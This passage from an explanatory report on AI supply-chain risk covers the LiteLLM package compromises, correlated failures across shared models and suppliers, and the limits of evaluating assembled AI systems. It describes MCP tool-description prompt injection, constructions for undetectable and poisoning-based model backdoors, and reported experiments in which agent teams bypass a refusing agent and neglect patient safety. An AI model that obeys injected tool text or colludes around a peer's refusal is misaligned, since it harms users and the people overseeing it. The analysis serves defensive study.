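Of the confirmed cases, only Mercor attributed its breach to LiteLLM. Checkmarx, a security company, said attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its code repositories and publish malicious software. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through Trivy and taken about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* connects six breaches to the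 campaign by reconstructing how attackers probably got in, which is weaker evidence than confirmation from a victim.

More breaches may follow, because deleting a malicious package does not cancel the passwords it stole. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original attack. SOCRadar saw a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign. Australian police have since charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP.

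### The second compromise of LiteLLM

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. No known evidence connects them to TeamPCP. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this attack to a mistake at LiteLLM itself.

On 27 May, someone at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team removed the file within about three hours but never revoked the key, so anyone who had copied the key could still use it.

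An attacker did so on 10 October. The agent system needed GitHub access to propose code changes, and BerriAI had given it a token belonging to the owner of the company's entire GitHub account. The attacker could use that token to change every repository, and soon stole tokens from two engineers as well.

The attacker then tried to make the release system build LiteLLM from a malicious repository. The change needed an approval the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. BerriAI had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to speed up releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang noted that the owner's token would have let the attacker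 remove the original rule anyway.

The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the release by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the staff had to wake the people with access to them.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM release, version 1.107.0. About four and a half hours after the release appeared, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the owner's expense. When the article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the compromised version.

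### What users could have noticed

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weakness | Aqua's incomplete replacement of Trivy's credentials | A LiteLLM key that nobody revoked |
| Route to PyPI | Direct upload, by most accounts | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Official Docker image | Safe | Malicious |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes, or 2 hours 32 minutes by PyPI's count | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
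| Downloads | About 47,000, or more than 119,000 by PyPI's count | About 49,000 |

In March, a careful user could have seen that something was wrong, because neither malicious version had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. Version 1.82.8 also had a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

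FutureSearch argued after the March attack that PyPI's Trusted Publishers system would have prevented it. The system accepts uploads from a specified build workflow and replaces long-lived passwords with short-lived ones. LiteLLM adopted it, separated the steps of its pipeline, and began signing its Docker images. In October the attacker took control of the pipeline, so checking that the release came from it would presumably have revealed nothing wrong. A user might have found the malware by comparing the package with LiteLLM's public source code, but few users do this for every update.

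People who relied on the official Docker image in March were safe, but the same precaution could have failed on 21 October. People who downloaded the image under the general label "latest" that day could have received the malicious version.

No user could have seen the original weakness in either attack. Aqua and BerriAI had each discovered an exposed credential weeks or months earlier and had started to deal with it, but only they could have known that the work was unfinished.

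Users could still have protected themselves without detecting anything, for example by using a lock file. This records the exact version and hash of every package in a product, so that the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. A lock file protects the product it belongs to, but people who install a software library the vendor publishes may still receive the newest version of its dependencies.

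Another method is to wait before installing new packages. PyPI recommended setting installation programs to ignore packages less than, for example, three days old. A three-day wait would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting also delays urgent repairs, so some update tools make an exception for security fixes. It works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, and in March people found the malware because they had installed it.

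### Tools that an agent picks while it runs

The hospital's vendor can list its packages before it puts the assistant into service, but an agent may choose some of its components during a task. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a program, called an MCP server, offer tools to a model. The server sends a name and description for each tool, and the agent's software adds these to the model's input. The model uses them to decide which tool to call, and the software then adds the tool's output to the input as well.

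The model receives its instructions, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which parts to follow. Someone who controls a tool's description can therefore include instructions for the agent. Suppose the vendor adds a tool for finding a pharmacy. If its description contained an instruction about how to handle patients' questions, the model might follow it while using the drug database, even if it never called the pharmacy tool. Ordinary malware scanners would probably miss the instruction because the description is only text.

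*MCPTox* (2025) measured how often this works. The researchers wrote 1,312 test cases for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, a malicious description was designed to make the agent misuse a legitimate tool. They tested 20 language models. The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases with OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, which the researchers attributed to their greater skill at following instructions. All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The test did not measure how common malicious descriptions are on real servers.

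Agents' plug-ins also bring in ordinary software, sometimes without anyone asking for it. This is how FutureSearch (2026) discovered the malicious LiteLLM release in March. One of its developers was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which automatically tried to start an MCP server that the company had mostly stopped using. A helper program downloaded the packages the server needed. One was LiteLLM, with no version specified, so the program fetched the release attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. A bug in the malware then crashed the machine.

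FutureSearch blamed the missing version number and the convenience of automatic downloads. Nobody had deceived the model, and the same thing could have happened with any program that installs packages when it starts. But with plug-ins, just opening an editor can install new software, and a company's list of approved packages may not include what its developers' agents download.

The vendor can reduce this risk by fixing the versions of the MCP servers it runs itself, and by saving each tool's description so that software can detect a change. Neither measure works for the tools' outputs, because a tool such as a drug-interaction database has to return new text whenever its information changes, and the vendor cannot approve every answer in advance. But it can limit what the agent can do after reading an answer, for instance by giving it no access to patient records and no way to send messages.

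## Why can one fault hit many organisations at once?

A fault in a widely used package such as LiteLLM can reach many organisations at the same time. Correlated failures occur together because several systems share a component or a cause. They need not raise the average number of failures, so a firm that studies only its own risk can miss them.

### A hundred firms and one component

Suppose 100 firms each use a different model, and each firm has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. If the failures are independent, meaning that one firm's failure doesn't make another's more likely, there will be one failure a year on average. Now suppose that all 100 firms rent the same model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that every firm fails when the model does. The average is still one failure a year, but now all 100 firms fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and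 none fail in the other years.

| | Independent failures | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures at all | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 firms fail | Practically zero | 1% |

Each firm would assess its own risk as 1% in both cases. Past experience can also mislead, because the shared model has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, while the independent firms would have about ten failures between them in that time.

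Most real cases fall between these extremes. If n firms each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the spread in the number of failures is

variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

For the 100 firms, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance nearly 11 times as large as it would be if the failures were independent. This matters most to whoever has to cope with all the failures together. If one hospital loses its booking system, its neighbours can take some of its patients, but not if they have lost the same system.

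### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, storing copies of pages close to users and blocking attacks. About 20% of the world's websites use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). On 18 November 2025 the network failed for more than five hours, affecting products including ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Claude reportedly had problems too.

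Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a single file. The file lists the traits, called features, that a machine-learning model on its network uses to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. Cloudflare sends a new copy to all its machines every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the list, and a query began to return duplicate entries. The list grew from about 60 features to more than the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed.

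Some database machines still had the old permissions, so the network alternately received good and bad files. It kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. They distributed a correct file at 14:30, and all services were working again by 17:06.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The newer one returned errors, while the older one kept working but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots could have turned away real people. The second version gave limited protection because both read the same file.

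OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Cloudflare, although they compete with each other and a customer might reasonably treat them as separate suppliers. A comparison of their models or market shares would not reveal this shared dependency. Cen uses the term "choke point" for an entity that many others depend on, and notes that it can be as small as a software project that one person maintains. Large suppliers can be choke points too. The recruitment software company HireVue reported in 2021 that 700 companies used its products, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. On Hugging Face, a small share of repositories accounts for nearly all downloads.

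### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that everybody grows. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm does not fail.

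In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates, using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but it gives both firms the same list.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. If a list doesn't rank her first, it ranks her too low for either firm to hire her. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

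| | The other firm uses its recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. The second firm can hire her only if the first one missed her, so it hires her 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. The average is 42%. If both firms use the algorithm, the first firm hires her 80% of the time. The second firm never does, because when the first firm misses her, the second firm's list has the same mistake. The average falls to 40%.

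Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore buy it, and each ends up with a lower chance of hiring the candidate than if neither had bought it. In this example, the problem disappears once the algorithm is right more than 84% of the time, because that is how often at least one of two independent sets of recruiters finds the candidate.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must still be better on average than the second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors always meet these conditions, and others never do.

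The loss can be small. In one of their examples, with three candidates, the firms' total benefit was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's benefit fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also constructed cases in which the benefit became negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

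### People whom every system rejects

An average can hide what happens to individuals. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied people who get a bad outcome from every system they deal with, such as applicants whom every employer's software rejects. They compared how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

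If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three will fail 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail 2% of people, that is 20 times the rate expected under independence, so H is 20.

The researchers trained prediction models on census and credit data, using either the same training examples for each model or different examples from the same population. Sharing examples generally raised H, though not in every case. Error rates stayed almost the same, so testing each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The effect was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group bias could miss it.

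Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Image models trained from scratch on one small dataset failed the same people more often than models built on a shared base, possibly because the base had learned from much more varied pictures. Among the models that shared a base, those where only a final layer was trained and the base was left unchanged had more failures in common than fully fine-tuned ones.

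A later paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview from any of the 20 firms. With the language models' rankings, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since the measure did not take their qualifications into account.

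### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also measured how alike language models are in general, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

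| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Stanford's HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another.

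Two models on the HELM leaderboard, one from Google and one from the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. Comparing errors can therefore suggest, but not prove, that models share an origin that neither supplier has declared.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, and good models would then agree with each other and be marked wrong. The percentages therefore don't show how much of the agreement comes from shared data or design. But the agreement is a problem, whatever its cause, for a customer who relies on two models to catch each other's mistakes.

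Newer studies found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

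Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers can get those problems right. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A calculation based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, so a buyer who compares models two at a time could underestimate the risk that all of them fail.

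### What a second model or supplier adds

The hospital's assistant has a filter that checks each answer, and the value of that check depends on whether the filter and the assistant make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

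Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the assistant accepts 10% of false claims and the filter accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the assistant accepts every false claim that the filter accepts, both accept 5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept 2.1%. The filter still stops most of the false claims that the assistant accepts, but about four times as many get through as the hospital would expect if it assumed independence.

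Choosing a filter from another model family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, it rose slightly. That share also depended on how accurate each model was.

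Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. The bracket in the formula for the 100 firms also gives the number of independent votes that nine such judges are worth:

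9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together.

Some combinations of models fail together less often than others. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by twelve models. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but voting still gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of models chosen for measured differences in their outputs agreed on wrong answers less often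 than equally capable groups. A buyer can compare outputs in this way without knowing how the models were made. For the hospital, a pharmacist or a fixed table of maximum doses would probably be a more independent check than another language model.

A second supplier can also keep a service running during an outage. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as the same data centre, they will be down together for more than nine hours.

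ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, but also uses several other providers. Anthropic blamed its outage on an unspecified infrastructure problem. OpenAI attributed its first outage that day to a routing error. No public evidence has confirmed a common cause.

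An outage at one supplier can overload another if users switch to it. If two suppliers of equal size serve as each other's backup, either one needs twice its usual capacity to take over. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT in this way, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't support this for the first outage. Duke University's *AI* (2026) status page recorded staff reports of trouble with OpenAI's services and then with Claude on the same morning.

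### The case for sharing

Many users can find faults in a shared component, and its maker can spread the cost of testing over all of them. Repairs can also be quicker. Cloudflare restored most of its services by distributing one correct file, and its customers had nothing to install. If each customer had run its own copy of the faulty software, each would have had to find and fix the problem. This advantage is smaller for downloaded models, because a repaired version does not replace the copies that people already have.

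The benefit of sharing a good model can also outweigh the harm from correlated mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. On average, applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. Applicants at the top of the shared ranking received several offers and could choose among them.

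Variety also has drawbacks. A second supplier means another contract, security review and set of prompts to write and test, and it gives one more company access to the data. The second supplier may also be worse than the first. On one of Kohli's tests, the panel of nine was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member alone was right 84.2%. Chen found that a varied group of models of similar quality did better than repeated answers from one model, but that combining models rarely beat the single best one.

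Suppose the 100 firms could avoid their shared component only by using smaller suppliers, each with a 3% annual chance of failure instead of 1%. The average number of failures would rise from one to three a year, but the chance of ten or more in a year would fall from 1% to about 0.09%. If the firms were hospitals, a hospital choosing only for itself would prefer the shared component. A health ministry responsible for all 100 might accept the extra failures to avoid the risk of every hospital failing at once.

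## Why can a single organisation not evaluate the whole chain?

The health ministry in that example already knew how often each supplier would fail. In practice, someone has to find this out by testing the product and inspecting its parts. Many researchers doubt that any one organisation can do this for a product assembled from other organisations' components. Their precise claim is that no participant can establish alone how the whole system will behave in every use and after every update.

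A single organisation can learn a great deal about the chain but cannot evaluate all of it, for five reasons: access, verification, combination, time and incentives. Some of these limits depend on the boundaries between companies, so cooperation could remove them. Others would remain even if one company owned every component, so several organisations working together might still not learn everything.

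### What each side cannot see

The hospital's vendor has the quantised model and the adapter, but not the base model's training data or training records. The base model's developer has those, but it has never seen the hospital's leaflets, the vendor's prompt or the patients' questions, and it cannot test for uses it doesn't know about. Some laboratories now let outside evaluators work on their premises, but those evaluators don't see the leaflets, prompt or questions either.

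Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *AI Supply Chains*, modelled this problem formally using a lineage graph of models and datasets. A builder usually knows which components it used directly, and perhaps what its suppliers used. They call connections between components further back than the builder can see "hidden interactions". For example, a firm may fine-tune a base model on a dataset it has bought, without knowing that the dataset and the base model share a source. The finished model may be overconfident about the shared material, and the firm has no reason to check for that.

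Even a builder that knows about an upstream choice may be unable to reverse it. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to distinguish water birds from land birds. They put varying pressure on the base models to treat pictures with water and land backgrounds equally, then fine-tuned the final layer of each model with a separate fairness goal. The stronger the pressure on the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost for a given level of fairness. The base model's fairness goal affected this trade-off more than the one used in fine-tuning. A builder that retrained more than the final layer might have had more freedom.

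The researchers also showed mathematically that fine-tuning can undo the base model's fairness. A supplier's evidence that its model is fair is therefore weak evidence that the product is fair.

### What gets lost between suppliers and builders

A supplier that won't share its model can still share information about it. Hopkins and colleagues studied how well this works for explanations of individual decisions.

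In one example of a hiring tool, one company's software reads a CV, another's extracts the relevant facts, a third's estimates the candidate's quality, and the employer's tool makes a recommendation. The employer has to explain each recommendation but can examine only its own part of the chain. Each company therefore calculates how much its software's output would change if each input changed slightly. The next company multiplies those figures by its own, following the chain rule from calculus.

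Multiplying the figures also multiplies the errors. If five companies each overstate the effect of a candidate's experience by 10%, the final explanation overstates it by 61%, because 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. In reality some companies would overstate the effect and others would understate it. Hopkins and colleagues proved a result for independent errors that average zero. In a chain of d companies, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

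a^(d−1) e + b (1 + a + a² + … + a^(d−2))

Here e is the expected squared error of the first company's explanation. The constants a and b depend on how sensitive each step is and how large the errors are. If a is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and the researchers showed that it is tight.

They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, comparing these chained explanations with ones computed with access to the whole system. The two differed more when chains were longer and when each model drew on more suppliers. A rejected candidate who followed the chained explanation would consistently have had to change more to get a different result than one who followed the whole-system explanation.

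The employer could avoid the problem by querying the whole chain directly, but a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which the employer would have to pay for. The theorem also covers only this kind of explanation. Hopkins and colleagues advise caution about passing on any information, but a file's hash or a model's release date loses no information when one company copies it from another.

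### Why training a model again proves little

An auditor cannot check a model by retraining it, because the weights will differ even if nobody has tampered with anything. Cesarano and Monperrus trace this partly to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. These differences build up over millions of training steps.

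Other steps can be repeated. If the hospital's vendor has the merged model and knows the volunteer's software and settings, it can quantise the model itself and check that it gets the same file. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend checking every repeatable step this way, so that only the training itself has to be taken on trust. They also suggest comparing several training runs statistically, though nobody can yet do this for the largest models.

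### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Even having the weights may not be enough to evaluate a model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant certain backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this service to applicants. The bank's tests don't reveal the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain such an alteration.

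The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the dishonest trainer's models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Someone with unlimited time might still find the key by trying every possibility.

The first version of the theorem applies to any classifier, but it assumes that testers can only send inputs and read outputs. The trainer adds a check to the model for a digital signature hidden in the input. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature or find an input that the altered model treats differently from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester who has the weights might notice the signature check, because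 the trainer does not try to hide it.

In the second version, the tester has all the weights and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. This version covers a simple type of network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The loan application is a list of numbers, x. The weights gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers, k, and chooses the gᵢ so that every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum also changes sign, so a rejection becomes an approval.

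The gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without k. Telling the difference would mean solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers. If the bank demanded proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data, the company could provide it, because it tampered only with the random numbers.

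### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that such backdoors are possible but gives no evidence that anyone has used one. Its second version covers networks with a single hidden layer, whereas a language model has many layers and training adjusts all of them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can find inputs that fool the network in the formula at least as well as inputs made with the key, so the key gives its owner no advantage.

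Bogdanov and colleagues then constructed a backdoor for deep networks that does give its owner an advantage. The honest and altered models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. With the key, the trainer can change any input considerably while keeping the output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can do this efficiently. The construction requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the approach to standard image classifiers.

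Backdoors planted only through poisoned data are easier to study. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot give them this kind of secrecy if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise a trigger with 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

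Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may become available only after an attack, and the result doesn't help anyone discover that a model has a backdoor. The 2022 theorem is therefore more a reason to worry about a dishonest trainer, or an intruder who controls training, than about strangers who plant text on the web.

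### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

Their method comes from an older idea for correcting unreliable programs. For example, a program might add numbers on a clock face but give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many values of u, the most common result is almost certainly correct. This works even if the program always gets x + y wrong when it adds them directly.

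Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues applied the idea to models that predict a quantity that depends almost linearly on the inputs. The user picks two random points on a straight line through the input of interest, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to get the prediction. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad outputs. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs for a few chosen inputs, but corrupting them for most random inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate.

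The basic method magnifies small errors roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. Related methods work for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. All of these methods need the real-world relationship to have a known, simple structure. Nobody has found such a structure for the answers to patients' questions, so the hospital's vendor cannot use these methods.

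The 2022 paper also proposed a simpler defence, in which the user adds random noise to the input several times and averages the outputs. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger alteration.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

If the hospital's assistant has ten components and each comes in five versions, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible combinations. Testing each one for a minute would take more than 18 years.

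That number overstates the problem for the vendor, which runs one assembly at a time. It matters more to a supplier that wants to know how its component will behave in every customer's product. If testers expect faults to involve only two components, they can test every pair of versions instead of every assembly. The ten components have 1,125 possible pairs of versions, and each assembly contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen assemblies can cover every pair. These tests could still miss faults that occur only when three components are combined.

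Testing the components separately is a poor substitute for testing the whole chain. Merged models and mixed datasets can show backdoors that don't appear in any of their parts alone. Recent experiments with teams of AI agents found a similar problem with ordinary, well-behaved models.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents running the same model on twelve tasks, each setting a business goal against an ethical one. Ten were consulting tasks based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, and two were programming tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. On a seven-point ethics scale, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher, or 2.27 points higher excluding refusals.

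Single agents refused unethical requests more often. When an agent in a team refused, the others stopped writing to it and sent their work to agents that cooperated. An evaluator who tested only the agent that refused would have found nothing wrong.

In a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible, so they had to choose which to favour. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, and ran each set-up about 30 times.

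With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did, a gap of about 16 or 17 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a test of the single agent nor the team's result on one task would have predicted the team's result on the other.

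The gap in the sepsis task arose mainly because no agent took responsibility for the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for less in the news task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

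Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and designed the goals to conflict, so the gaps may be smaller in everyday work. The experiments are good evidence that a combination needs its own evaluation, but the researchers controlled every agent, so the experiments don't show that one organisation is unable to carry it out. Such an evaluation is harder when the agents have different makers. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes products in which a main agent hands parts of a job to specialised agents, often from different companies. The product's builder can test the agents together but may be unable to change another company's agent.

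### Evaluations go out of date

An evaluation describes a system as it was during the test. If each of the assistant's ten components changes at random once every 90 days on average, one of them changes about every nine days. A two-week evaluation then has about a one-in-five chance of finishing before the next change.

Many changes are harmless, and the vendor can delay some by keeping its packages and models at fixed versions. It has less control over changes to outside services, and old versions eventually stop receiving security patches. Some updates also affect several parts of the chain at once. For example, developers often build both their training and serving software on the same ready-made container from Nvidia, so one update to the container changes the environment for both.

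### The four gaps

Ordinary software has tools for managing many of these problems. Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that these tools provide but that AI systems do not yet have.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | An independent way to confirm that a component is what its maker claims | An intruder in a developer's training system adds a backdoor, and the model still gets a valid signed record |
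| Versioning | A way to fix a whole tested assembly and return to it later | A provider replaces the model behind its API, and a customer can restore its old prompt and filter but not the old model |
| Observability | Signals that show when behaviour has changed and which component caused it | Answers get worse, but the monitoring screen shows normal speed and few errors |
| Traceability | A full list of what a component came from and what others made from it | Stanford researchers recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B, but nobody could list them all |

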